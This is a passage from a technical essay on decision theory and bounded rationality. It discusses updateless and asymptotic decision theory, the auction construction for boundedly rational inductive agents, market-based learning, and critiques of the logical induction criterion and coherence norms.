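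| After tails | After heads | Payoff for tails | Payoff for heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| $5 | $10 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| $10 | $5 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

The best policy is to take the $5 after tails and the $10 after heads. But an agent that decides after seeing the coin won't follow it. After tails, there is no bonus, so the $10 is better. After heads, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done after tails, which it can no longer change, so the $10 is again better. The agent therefore averages $10 instead of the $57.50 it would average under the best policy.

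Garrabrant admits the problem may seem contrived but thinks the same situation arises all the time. For example, someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players also have to consider how they would have played the hands they weren't dealt. The agent's behaviour is also unstable, because before the coin toss it would want to commit to taking the $5 after tails, or rewrite its own program so that it did.

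Updateless decision theory solves the problem for a Bayesian agent. The agent uses the probabilities it had before it saw the coin to choose a policy, which specifies an action for each possible result, and then follows that policy. Soares and Fallenstein also regard choosing policies instead of individual actions as a promising idea for decision theory.

This is much harder when the agent computes the hidden fact itself. Suppose the bonus depends on whether a remote digit of pi is even, and the agent has already calculated the digit. To choose a policy, it would need probabilities that are still uncertain about the digit but reliable about everything else, including how the predictor works. A Bayesian forms all its beliefs by updating one initial distribution, so it can leave out the update on a particular fact. A logical inductor has no such distribution. Its early prices are uncertain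 about the digit, but they may also be nonsense about the predictor. By the time they are sensible about the predictor, they may already reflect the digit's value.

A designer could pick a day in advance and have the agent choose its policies using that day's prices, but the theory doesn't determine which day is right. Garrabrant mentions an attempt to build inductors, called universal inductors, with an initial distribution the agent could return to, but reports that they don't work for this purpose.

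### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is meant to evaluate untaken actions without exploration. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a September 2018 essay, describes an agent with a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models of its environment. Each model is a program that takes a strategy as input and outputs a payoff, which may be random.

The agent first tests each model by using the logical inductor to compare the payoff it expects if placed in that model with the payoff it expects in the real environment. It discards models for which the two differ by more than a small margin, which shrinks over time. From the remaining models, it picks the one in which its best choice has the highest expected payoff, then makes that choice.

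In the $5 and $10 problem, suppose one model predicts that taking the $10 yields $10 and another predicts that it yields nothing. If the agent has been taking the $5, both models correctly give its payoff as $5, so both pass the check. But the agent can achieve $10 in the first model and only $5 in the second, so it chooses the first and takes the $10. If a third model predicted $1,000 for taking the $10, the agent would take the $10, receive only $10, and discard the model.

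Here, the bets are on what a model outputs for a given strategy. The deductive process can settle such a bet by running the model, even if the agent never uses that strategy, so a false estimate can't survive as it did in Garrabrant's example.

ADT also solves a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. The agent gets $1,000 for choosing action 2, and $1 million if the predictor expects it to choose action 1. The predictor can't foresee exploration, so an agent that learns by exploring comes to choose action 2 and misses the million. In the ADT agent's correct model, the same strategy determines both the choice and the prediction. Always choosing action 1 therefore earns $1 million in that model, while always choosing action 2 earns $1,000, so the agent chooses action 1 if it learns to use this model.

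The finite list of models is a serious limitation, because with an infinite list the agent's optimism could trap it. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, but for every number n there is a model in which the shocks stop after n presses and every later press is rewarded. However many shocks the agent has received, some model it hasn't refuted predicts a reward on the next press, so it keeps pressing. ADT also considers each choice separately instead of planning sequences of actions. It doesn't solve the coin problem either, because the agent still chooses after it knows the result.

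Even for single choices, the guarantee is weaker than expected. According to a theorem in the original paper on ADT, the agent eventually does at least as well as every strategy on its list, provided that the payoff depends only on which action an agent takes and not on how it decides. The 2018 essay gives a counterexample. A predictor works out which of two boxes an ADT agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other one. One box is also shiny and worth an extra $10. Anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff, so the problem meets the theorem's condition, but the ADT agent never gets the $1,000. It switches unpredictably between the boxes because the one it leaves is always better, and it earns about $5 a round, while an agent that always took the plain box would earn about $500.

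The essay therefore proposes a stricter condition, under which the agent must not expect to do better by optimising for some other model. It conjectures that ADT performs well when all its models satisfy this condition, but gives no proof and says the conjecture is probably false. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a follow-up published a month later, gives a proof under further conditions and a second check on the models. For any model the agent is reasonably likely to use, the payoff from plugging in an action must agree with the payoff expected when the agent itself is plugged in and takes that action.

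ADT thus replaces the problem of untaken actions with the problem of finding a good list of models. This is progress if a designer can supply the list, but a logical inductor was meant to learn patterns nobody listed in advance.

### Whether decision theory can be weakened in the same way

The logical induction criterion resembles the older requirement that no Dutch book be possible, but it is weak enough for a limited reasoner to meet. Demski proposed looking for a similarly weakened standard in decision theory. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, recommends the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Demski wanted to derive all of expected utility theory from arguments like the Dutch book argument, then relax those arguments for agents with limited computing power.

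Garrabrant wasn't optimistic about the plan, and the two discussed it in the comments. He didn't think Dutch books had led to the invention of logical induction. He thought the connection appeared only afterwards, and that a formal justification of an existing theory doesn't necessarily help anyone create a new one. However, he said he didn't fully stand behind this objection.

Garrabrant's main objection to Demski's plan was that the analogy between logical uncertainty and decision theory fails. Logical uncertainty is roughly probability theory for reasoners with limited resources, so it made sense to weaken the Dutch book argument. But the hard part of decision theory is how an agent should choose when it is part of the world it reasons about, and Garrabrant didn't think this was just expected utility theory with limited resources. If Demski's plan succeeded, it would produce agents with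 preferences over worlds that contain them, but Garrabrant thought that combining existing expected utility theory with logical inductors would probably get almost that far.

Demski replied that the foundations of expected utility theory were less solid than Garrabrant assumed, and that an explanation found after the fact can also be fruitful. Demski gave max-margin classifiers, a family of machine learning methods, as a possible example, because the theory that explained why they worked later led to new algorithms. Demski didn't expect a full theory of agents that are part of their world, but hoped for a decision theory that handles logical uncertainty and stays consistent over time, without a designer having to choose beforehand how long to run the logical inductor. That would address Garrabrant's second obstacle.

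Another participant suspected that Dutch book arguments, taken literally, are probably invalid for agents embedded in the world, because they assume unlimited computation and a view from outside the world. But the participant saw this as a reason to re-examine the arguments, which supported Demski's project.

Demski carried out the first half of the plan in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*. A bookmaker offers the agent a series of trades, then reveals which statements are true. The agent is irrational if the bookmaker can make it regret the trades whatever happens. For example, one person in Demski's earlier list values an event at 4.2 units and the two possibilities that make it up at 1.1 and 3.4. If this person holds the possibility worth 3.4, they would pay half a unit to exchange it for the whole event. Once the bookmaker reveals which possibility is true, they have something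 worth either 3.4 or 1.1, minus the half unit.

Demski uses such arguments to derive a version of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory. It differs from Jeffrey's mainly in allowing probabilities and values to be infinitely small. Demski concedes that this is not a very big generalisation and that the result supports Garrabrant's comment, but hopes to develop something more interesting from it.

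The agent that always takes $5 gives another reason to side with Garrabrant. Demski also proves that an agent can avoid these regrets if its preferences fit some set of probabilities and values. An agent can satisfy all the rules while expecting $5 from the $5 and $1 from the $10, and giving a tiny or even infinitely small probability to taking the $10. The bookmaker can't make it regret this, because the rules constrain how its values fit together, not whether its estimate for the $10 is correct. To rule out this agent, a theory needs a standard that applies to the choices themselves. Demski later helped develop one with Oesterheld and Conitzer in their work on bounded inductive rationality.

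## A criterion for choices instead of beliefs

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge an agent by the options it chooses and the rewards it expects from them. They call an agent that meets their standard a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Such an agent receives advice from many fast programs. If a program keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent has to test its advice repeatedly, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards keep falling short of the predictions. The agent that always takes $5 fails this standard because it never tests the prediction that taking the $10 yields $10.

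### Options, estimates and promises

In round $t$, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one and estimates its reward as $\alpha_t$, then receives the actual reward $r_t$, which is between 0 and 1 dollar. The options can change completely from one round to the next, and earlier choices may affect later options, but the agent only tries to do well in the current round.

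For example, the agent might have to choose between 60 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if a remote binary digit of pi is 1. If fast programs can't predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 60 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory in which this choice is rational, but the agent has to learn it from a long series of such choices, so they don't expect it to get the first one right.

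A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$ for choosing it. The criterion is relative to a set of hypotheses chosen by the designer. The set could be all programs of up to 8 megabytes, but Oesterheld and colleagues usually admit every program that runs within some time limit, such as a constant times $t^2$ steps in round $t$.

### The two conditions

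A BRIA must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. For every margin ε, however small, there must be a round after which

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t - r_t) \leq \varepsilon$$

always holds. Underestimates are no violation.

The other condition, called coverage, applies to hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. The agent rejects a hypothesis in round t if $h_t > \alpha_t$, and tests it by choosing the option it recommends. If M is the set of rounds that count as tests, the hypothesis's record up to round T is

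$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \leq T}(r_t - h_t).$$

A promise of 90 cents followed by a reward of 50 cents lowers the record by 40 cents. The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if the record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. The second case requires infinitely many tests, because each test lowers the record by at most a dollar. A BRIA covers every hypothesis in the set.

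Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a ticket on a new remote binary digit of pi or an amount of cash that varies from round to round. An agent that always takes the ticket and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 dollar doesn't overestimate on average, even though it ignores the cash.

We now add the hypothesis "take the cash", which promises exactly x. Its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually stay at x or above, and since it can't overestimate, it must earn at least x on average. It could still do so by taking the cash every time, even when x is 20 cents. To prevent this, we add the hypothesis "take the ticket", which promises 49 cents. If the digits behave like coin tosses in the test rounds, each test raises the record by a cent on average, so the agent can't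 keep rejecting this hypothesis either. It must expect, and on average earn, at least the larger of x and 49 cents. Repeating the argument with promises ever closer to 50 cents shows that the agent must take the ticket when x is below 50 cents and the cash when x is above 50 cents, except in a vanishing share of rounds.

The promises matter because an agent that only compared policies' average rewards could be misled by the choice of test rounds. Suppose the options pay 20 or 40 cents in even rounds and 60 or 90 cents in odd ones. One policy always picks the larger amount. Another picks 40 in even rounds but only 60 in odd ones. If the agent tests the first policy in even rounds and the second in odd rounds, the worse policy appears to earn 60 cents and the better one only 40. But the better policy can promise 40 cents in even rounds and 90 in odd ones, and its rewards will match its promises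 whichever rounds the agent tests.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. It bids the reward it promises, or all the money in its account if that is less. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example

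$$A(n, i) = \frac{1}{n\, i^2}$$

dollars for hypothesis i in round n.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 60 cents in cash and a ticket on a new binary digit of pi. Hypothesis 1 recommends the ticket and promises 90 cents, while hypothesis 2 recommends the cash and promises 60. In round 1 both accounts are empty, so both bid nothing. Say that hypothesis 1 wins the tie and the ticket is worthless. The allowances then bring the accounts to 100 and 25 cents. If the next two tickets are worthless as well, the auction continues as follows, in cents:

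| Round | Bids of 1 and 2 | Choice and reward | Allowances of 1 and 2 | Accounts of 1 and 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 and 25 | Ticket, 0 | 50 and 12.5 | 60 and 37.5 |
| 3 | 60 and 37.5 | Ticket, 0 | 33.3 and 8.3 | 33.3 and 45.8 |
| 4 | 33.3 and 45.8 | Cash, 60 | 25 and 6.3 | 58.3 and 66.3 |

In round 4, hypothesis 2 pays 45.8 cents and receives 60. From then on it can bid its full 60 cents. Hypothesis 1 wins again whenever it has saved more than 60 cents, but it then pays more than 60 cents for tickets worth 50 on average. Each win therefore costs it more than 10 cents on average. It can't lose more than its allowance, about $14.40 over the first million rounds, so it can win only about 140 more auctions in that time, on average.

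Without an allowance, a hypothesis that lost its money in a run of bad luck could never bid again. If allowances were too large, the agent would keep acting on promises it has no reason to trust. Each hypothesis's allowance must therefore add up to infinity over time, while the average total paid per round to all hypotheses must shrink to zero.

The first condition follows from the accounts. Their total balance is the allowances plus the rewards, minus the winning bids, which are also the agent's estimates. No active account goes below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With the allowances above, that limit is less than $24 over the first million rounds.

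Coverage follows because a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have had too little money to bid the full amount it promised. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis had less than a dollar each time, despite an unlimited allowance. It must therefore have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, so its record falls without limit.

The auction needs to run only finitely many hypotheses at a time, because it can withhold hypothesis i's allowance until after round i. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q may grow as slowly as the designer likes. If q grows more slowly, new hypotheses join the auction later.

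The agent can't be as fast as the hypotheses, though. If it were, one of them could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent won't choose and promise a dollar. The agent would reject this hypothesis every time it had an alternative and expected less than a dollar. But it could never test the hypothesis, so the agent wouldn't be a BRIA.

### Options with guaranteed or unpredictable rewards

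Suppose that in every round a fast program can identify an option and calculate a reward that the option is sure to give if the agent chooses it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is eventually at least as high as the average of these calculated rewards. A hypothesis that recommends these options and promises these rewards is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The theorem applies even without a formal proof that each option gives the calculated reward, as long as it does.

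This protects a BRIA against Dutch books in the long run. If it can always refuse a bookmaker's bets and keep 50 cents, it will average at least 50 cents. A BRIA also solves the choice between $5 and $10, once the rewards are scaled to between 0 and 1.

In Newcomb's problem, a BRIA learns to turn down the smaller sum, as evidential decision theory recommends. This is guaranteed only if turning it down pays well every time, so the predictor must also predict the rounds in which the agent is only testing a hypothesis. In Garrabrant's version, where the predictor can't predict exploration, an unexpected choice of the $5 pays only $6, so the theorem guarantees much less.

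Another theorem covers options whose rewards are fixed but unpredictable, such as a ticket on a remote digit of pi. Suppose a fast program can calculate an average reward for the option in each round, such as 50 cents. Suppose also that no program with the BRIA's computing time can use the information available beforehand to pick out an infinite series of rounds in which the option pays a different amount on average. Then the BRIA earns at least the calculated average in the long run.

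The rewards must be unpredictable to the agent, not just to the slightly faster hypotheses, because the agent chooses when to test each hypothesis. If it could predict the digits, it could test "take the ticket" only when the digit was 0 and then reject the hypothesis for its bad record. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same result, with probability 1, for rewards that are truly random and independent. A BRIA choosing among lotteries with easily computed averages therefore learns to take the best one, as expected utility theory recommends.

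### Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other in every round. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma ($2 each for cooperating, $1 each for defecting, $3 for a lone defector and nothing for the other player), defecting guarantees a player at least $1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every BRIA earns at least this guaranteed amount on average in the long run, if its hypotheses include the simplest programs. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than the guaranteed amount, there are two BRIAs whose play comes as close to it as we like. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time, since mutual cooperation gives each player $2.

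The two agents can keep cooperating even though a hypothesis could recommend defecting and promise $3. In the paper's construction, they cooperate in most rounds, say 96%, and always expect $1.50. The other 4% of rounds are tests, in which one agent tries each of its two moves while the other defects, the response that hurts the first agent most. The hypothesis that promises $3 for defecting gets only $1 in every test, so its record falls without limit and the agent may go on rejecting it. Each agent earns $1.97 per round on average, more than it expects, so neither overestimates.

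The result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, which show that players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors later. Oesterheld and colleagues say the two are unrelated, because a BRIA gives no weight to what happens after the current round. BRIAs keep cooperating because the tests make defection look unprofitable.

The theorem establishes only that suitable pairs of BRIAs exist. The two agents in the proof coordinate their tests, and no result shows that two agents that each run their own auction would cooperate. The criterion also allows much less attractive outcomes. For example, both players could cooperate in 55% of rounds while player 2 defects alone in the other 45%. Player 1 would earn $1.10 per round on average and player 2 would earn $2.45. Because $1.10 is more than the guaranteed dollar, a BRIA can stay close to this pattern forever.

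The example also shows a weakness in the coverage condition. Defecting would earn $3 in most rounds, but the agent tests it only in the rounds when it pays $1. Promises protect a hypothesis against such unrepresentative tests if it can predict what its advice will pay in each round, but not if it can't distinguish the test rounds from the rest.

### What an untaken option would have paid

Much of the research on learning from rewards instead judges an agent by its regret, which here means how much more it would have earned by following some other policy. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this standard because an option the agent didn't take may have no well-defined value, and because an agent with low regret can still earn low rewards.

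They illustrate the first problem with a choice they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take. If it was going to take the 50 cents, the other option would be worth a dollar, so it should take that instead. If it was going to take the other option, that option would be worth nothing, so it should take the 50 cents. So no logically omniscient agent can take the option it knows to be best in this situation.

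A deterministic agent also has at least 50 cents of regret in every round, whichever option it takes. A BRIA learns to take the 50 cents almost every time, because the hypothesis that promises 50 cents is always correct, while one that promises a dollar for the other option gets nothing whenever the agent tests it. The criterion doesn't count the dollar that the other option would have paid, because no agent ever receives it.

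A version of Newcomb's problem shows how minimising regret can reduce rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$ dollars, and option 2 pays $p/4$ more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 75 cents but has 25 cents of regret, because option 2 would have paid a dollar. An agent that always takes option 2 earns 25 cents and has no regret. The agent's average regret is $p^2/4$, which is smallest at $p = 0$, the policy that earns the least.

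An agent can often keep regret low by randomising, if the environment can't predict the random numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always do this, but they don't think a theory of rational choice should depend on it.

### Comparison with logical induction

A logical inductor and a BRIA both have to withstand a large class of fast programs, and both can be built as markets that reward programs for being right. The criteria differ in these respects:

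| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner produces | A price for every statement | A choice and an estimate of its reward |
| Who challenges it | Traders that bet at its prices | Hypotheses that promise rewards |
| What settles a challenge | Proved statements | Rewards the agent receives |
| What counts as failure | A trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk | The agent overestimates on average, or keeps rejecting a hypothesis without a bad enough record |
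| Untaken options | It has conditional prices for them, but bets on them are void | They have no value, but the agent must test promises that exceed its estimate |

The last row shows why the two theories treat the agent that always takes $5 differently. In a logical inductor, a hypothesis can use void bets to lower the value of another hypothesis's recommendation. In the auction, it can only outbid the other hypothesis, and it then has to pay if its own advice earns less. A hypothesis that is pessimistic about the $10 bids low and loses the auction.

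Logical induction is a much broader theory of belief. Its prices for related statements become consistent with each other, whereas a BRIA need not have probabilities at all, and its estimates for different decision problems need not be consistent with any. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger version of their criterion could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. For playing games, *Math for AI safety* suggests having a logical inductor price the statement that the opponent will cooperate. A BRIA can learn to play without estimating how likely this is.

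A BRIA also learns only from rewards it has received. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that these decision problems must give their rewards at a fixed point in time, so they can depend only on questions that a finite calculation settles. They can depend on the value of a remote digit of pi, but not on whether pi contains infinitely many 7s. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to both kinds of claim, and even to statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

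Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor by adding random or random-looking exploration. If so, a logical inductor's beliefs would be enough to produce good choices, as long as the agent also keeps testing its alternatives. They don't want to require such exploration, for the same reason they reject regret as a standard.

### No deadline for good choices

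Both conditions concern the long run, so a BRIA can make bad choices for its first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how an agent should best use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any problem it might face. They contrast their approach with bounded optimality, Stuart Russell's proposal to look for the best program that a given machine can run. That standard also applies in the short run, but the designer must find the program, which is generally hard.

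The auction limits overestimation from the first round, but the agent may take an extremely long time to find a good option. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always pays 50 cents, hypothesis 10 recommends one that always pays 60, and both promise exactly these amounts. If the other hypotheses bid nothing, hypothesis 1 wins every auction until hypothesis 10 has saved more than 50 cents. If hypothesis $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ dollars in round $n$, that takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds, and the agent earns 10 cents less than it could in each of them.

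An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ also meets the requirements and reduces the wait to about 660 rounds. But it raises the limit on total overestimation in the first million rounds from $24 to about $3,290, or a third of a cent per round. A designer can therefore choose between slower learning and more expensive tests. With either choice, a hypothesis far down the list still has a long wait, as a late trader does in the logical induction algorithm.

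### Choices with later consequences

A BRIA judges an option only by its reward in the same round. Suppose planting a seed pays nothing today but makes a harvest worth a dollar possible tomorrow. A hypothesis that recommends planting can't promise more than zero without overestimating, so a hypothesis that recommends an option paying a cent today will outbid it.

Older market-based methods address this problem. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) places BRIAs and logical induction in a tradition that includes John Holland's bucket brigade and Eric Baum's Hayek machine. In these systems, the winner of an auction pays its bid to the previous winner. If a program wins the chance to harvest with a bid of 90 cents, the program that planted the seed receives the 90 cents, so planting becomes profitable.

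According to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Holland's system was flawed because programs could create money out of nothing, and later designs strictly conserved it. The BRIA auction deliberately creates money through the allowances, because without new money it couldn't keep testing hypotheses that had failed.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, applied Baum's idea to groups of agents that share one language model but have different instructions. The agents bid for the right to act, pay the previous winner, and drop out when they go bankrupt. Each new agent bids slightly more than its current competitors, so it gets at least one chance to act. On a standard set of mathematics problems, groups based on Llama 3.1 8B initially answered 15.9% correctly. After training, the average run reached 43.9%, below the officially reported 51.9% for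 the model working alone, though the best run reached 57%. These agents aren't BRIAs, because each makes the same bid in every situation, even when its advice is worth more.

Hypotheses could also bid for whole plans, but it is unclear whether a later bidder should be able to take over a plan halfway. Suppose a plan pays 90 or 10 cents, depending on a coin toss after the first step. It is worth 50 cents on average, so a hypothesis can bid up to 50 without expecting a loss. If others can force a sale after the toss, one of them will offer 55 cents when the plan is about to pay 90 and nothing when it is about to pay 10. The first hypothesis then gets 55 or 10 cents, an average of 32.5, so it will no longer bid the 50 cents the plan is worth. If nobody can force a sale, a hypothesis that was rich early on can buy up decisions far into the future and keep better hypotheses out. Oesterheld and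 colleagues mention that an auction for combinations of options could optimise across several decisions, but they don't develop one.

### The cost of thinking

The criterion limits how long each hypothesis may run but deducts nothing from the reward for the time used, or for the computation the agent uses to run the auction. A hypothesis that uses all its time to raise the reward by a hundredth of a cent will therefore outbid a much quicker one.

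A designer can include some of these costs in the rewards. With the earlier 40-cent ticket on a digit, buying at once earns 10 cents on average, while running a program that first computes the digit for 10 cents earns 20. If these are the two options, with rewards scaled to fit between 0 and 1, a BRIA would learn to run the program. But the designer has to combine the computation and the purchase into one option. If they are separate choices in successive rounds, the first round's reward reflects only the 10-cent cost, so the agent won't compute the digit.

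## Whether resisting exploitation is the right test of belief

Logical induction rests on the idea that a limited reasoner is rational if no equally limited opponent can exploit it. If a program can keep winning money from a reasoner at limited risk, the reasoner's prices contain a mistake that it could have found by running the same program. If no such program exists, any remaining mistakes are too hard for anyone with those limits to find, so it would be unfair to call the reasoner irrational for making them.

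Garrabrant and colleagues defend this idea mainly by pointing to its consequences. They designed their algorithm to have only two of the properties on their list, computability and resistance to exploitation, then proved that ten others follow, including coherence in the limit and good calibration. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well. But the list consists of properties that earlier writers found attractive. A critic can accept every theorem and still doubt that being open to exploitation is what makes beliefs irrational.

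### The opponent has to be weaker

No reasoner that runs on a computer could pass this test if it is taken literally. Suppose each day brings a new version of the statement χ, which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. An opponent with about as much computing time as the reasoner can run the reasoner's program, learn the price and bet on the right side every time. Its risk stays limited if it waits for a proof to settle each bet before placing the next. Requiring orders to change gradually with the price doesn't help, because this opponent works out its order beforehand and doesn't need to react to the price.

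A logical inductor escapes this problem because it uses far more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. The test is therefore whether a much weaker opponent can exploit the reasoner. It seems fair to blame a reasoner for a mistake that such an opponent can find, but passing the test does not show that the reasoner has done all it could. A logical inductor may spend an astronomical amount of time on one day's prices and still miss a pattern it could have found in a fraction of that time, as long as no polynomial-time program can find it.

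### Why money, polynomial time and unlimited losses

The traders in the logical induction algorithm are programs that the reasoner runs itself, and no real money changes hands. Their accounts are a way of keeping score, so bets can be used to judge beliefs even though people who never bet can't lose money. Money is a convenient way to keep score because gains add up. A trader can combine a cent won on a digit of pi with a cent won on the output of a program.

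Accuracy might seem a more natural test than resistance to exploitation, and for repeated claims the two are closely related. Suppose a reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 23 cents when a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells one share a day gains 13 cents on average. The reasoner's average squared error is 0.1069, while a price of 10 cents would have reduced it to 0.09. The difference, 0.0169, is the square of the trader's average gain in dollars. Accuracy can't be measured this way for statements that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, but a trader can still profit if the prices of such a statement and its negation don't add up to a dollar.

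A trader's profit also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. An engineer might assign accurate probabilities to claims about thousands of remote digits, but wrongly assign 99% probability to the claim that a program controlling a train's brakes never fails. A trader who sells one share in that claim gains 99 cents, whether or not anyone runs the train.

The restriction to polynomial time is harder to defend as part of the meaning of rationality. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it partly because polynomial-time programs are easy to combine, and it makes sense only in the long run. On day 1,000, a program that needs $n^{100}$ steps would take $10^{300}$ steps, while one that needs $1.01^n$ would take about 21,000. The reasoner must resist exploitation by the first program but not the second, even though the second is faster until about day 117,000. With a different class of opponents,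 a different set of reasoners would pass the test. So we can use the theory to judge whether a reasoner is rational relative to a class of opponents, but not whether it is rational in general.

The test has to allow some losses, because anyone who has computed a digit can win something from a reasoner who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any losses whose total stays below some limit, however high. This gives odd results. Suppose one reasoner loses a dollar a day to some trader for a million days and nothing afterwards, while another loses 1/n dollars on day n forever. After a million days, the first has lost a million dollars and the second about $14.39. Yet only the second is sure to fail the test, because its total losses will eventually pass any limit.

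A stricter standard could limit each trader's winnings according to the length of its program. The algorithm in "Logical Induction" already keeps each trader's gains below a fixed amount, so some such standard is achievable. The standard would depend on the choice of programming language, but would at least make early losses count.

### A standard that replaces the ideal

Demski has the most ambitious view of what a theory like logical induction could achieve. Demski thinks that once we have a good enough account of how limited reasoners should approach an ideal, the ideal itself may no longer matter much.

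Logical induction is Demski's main example. Demski had earlier proposed an ideal assignment of probabilities to logical statements, chosen so that a computer could approximate it. Garrabrant and Benya Fallenstein modified this proposal and noticed that the approximation itself had a desirable property. Further work on such properties led to logical induction. The prices of a logical inductor still approach a coherent limit, but the theory is mainly about how the prices behave as they approach it.

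Demski sees the same thing in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, and a driver can't work out which side to choose just from knowing that other drivers are rational. One response is to study how players learn. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that players who learn to make calibrated predictions of each other approach a correlated equilibrium, a more general kind in which players can coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. For someone building a program to play games, the learning rule is more useful than the definition of the equilibrium. If no feasible learning rule led players to an equilibrium, Demski would have less reason to consider it rational.

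Demski acknowledges that the ideal doesn't always disappear. Some theorems start with agents who accept any change that makes things better in one respect and worse in none, and prove that such agents end up acting on a set of probabilities. Demski rejects the conclusion that these improvements are fundamental and that we no longer need probabilities, because limited agents rarely find an improvement with no drawbacks and need probabilities to make trade-offs.

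A more serious objection is that the logical induction criterion can't yet be used to find faults in a reasoner's beliefs on a particular day. A reasoner who gives φ 50% and "not φ" 30% today violates the laws of probability but not the criterion, which no beliefs over a finite number of days can violate. Demski wanted norms that limited reasoners can follow, and has asked whether one could limit the reasoner's computing power further and prove something about its behaviour at finite times. Until someone does, the laws of probability are still useful for finding faults in particular beliefs.

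### The ideal as a measure of limited reasoners

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compares perfect Bayesian reasoning to a Carnot engine, an ideal engine that can't be built but sets the limit on how efficient real heat engines can be. On this view, limited reasoners don't need a separate theory of rationality, because their methods work to the extent that they approximate Bayes.

Bayes' theorem explains why different methods of reasoning work and when they will fail, which a betting criterion does not explain. The methods include those of a doctor who considers how rare a disease is, a weather forecaster who combines several models, and a mathematician who trusts a conjecture more after checking a hundred cases.

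Demski pointed out that a limited reasoner has no way to measure its distance from the ideal. An engineer, by contrast, can calculate the Carnot limit and compare an engine with it. An engine that runs between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, so one that achieves 40% is at four fifths of the limit.

Staffel has tried to make "approximates" more precise. She argues that becoming more coherent benefits thinkers who will never be fully coherent, as long as they approach coherence in the right way. The example of φ at 50% and "not φ" at 30% shows why the way matters. Here a lower score, the sum of the squared errors, is better:

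| φ and "not φ" | Distance of the total from 100% | Score if φ is true | Score if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 20 points | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 55% and 35% | 10 points | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 points | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 80% and 15% | 5 points | 0.06 | 1.36 |

Even moving halfway to the nearest coherent pair improves the score, whether or not φ is true. Moving to 80% and 15% also makes the beliefs more coherent, but if φ is false, it makes the score almost twice as bad.

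This works because the reasoner knows that exactly one of the two statements is true. For a claim about an unknown digit, the only coherent probability is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so advice to move towards coherence doesn't help a reasoner who doesn't know which it is. Staffel's approach is therefore better suited to inconsistencies that a reasoner can see than to logical facts it hasn't discovered.

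Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers Bayesian decision theory essentially correct, but only for someone who has reached a judgement on everything relevant to a decision and thought through all the implications. He calls this state "opinionated equilibrium" and observes that we are rarely in it. People aren't obliged to have an opinion about everything or to be aware of every possibility, so Bradley thinks limited agents need their own norms, which start from the judgements and resources they actually have. A logical inductor is much more opinionated than Bradley's agents, because it has a price for every statement in its language every day.

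### Coherence relative to the logic a reasoner knows

Hacking's proposal to replace logical possibility with personal possibility leads to a standard that applies today. A reasoner who hasn't computed a digit of pi can't rule out any of its ten possible values, so it may give each one 10%. But it knows that exactly one is right, so its ten probabilities must add up to 100%.

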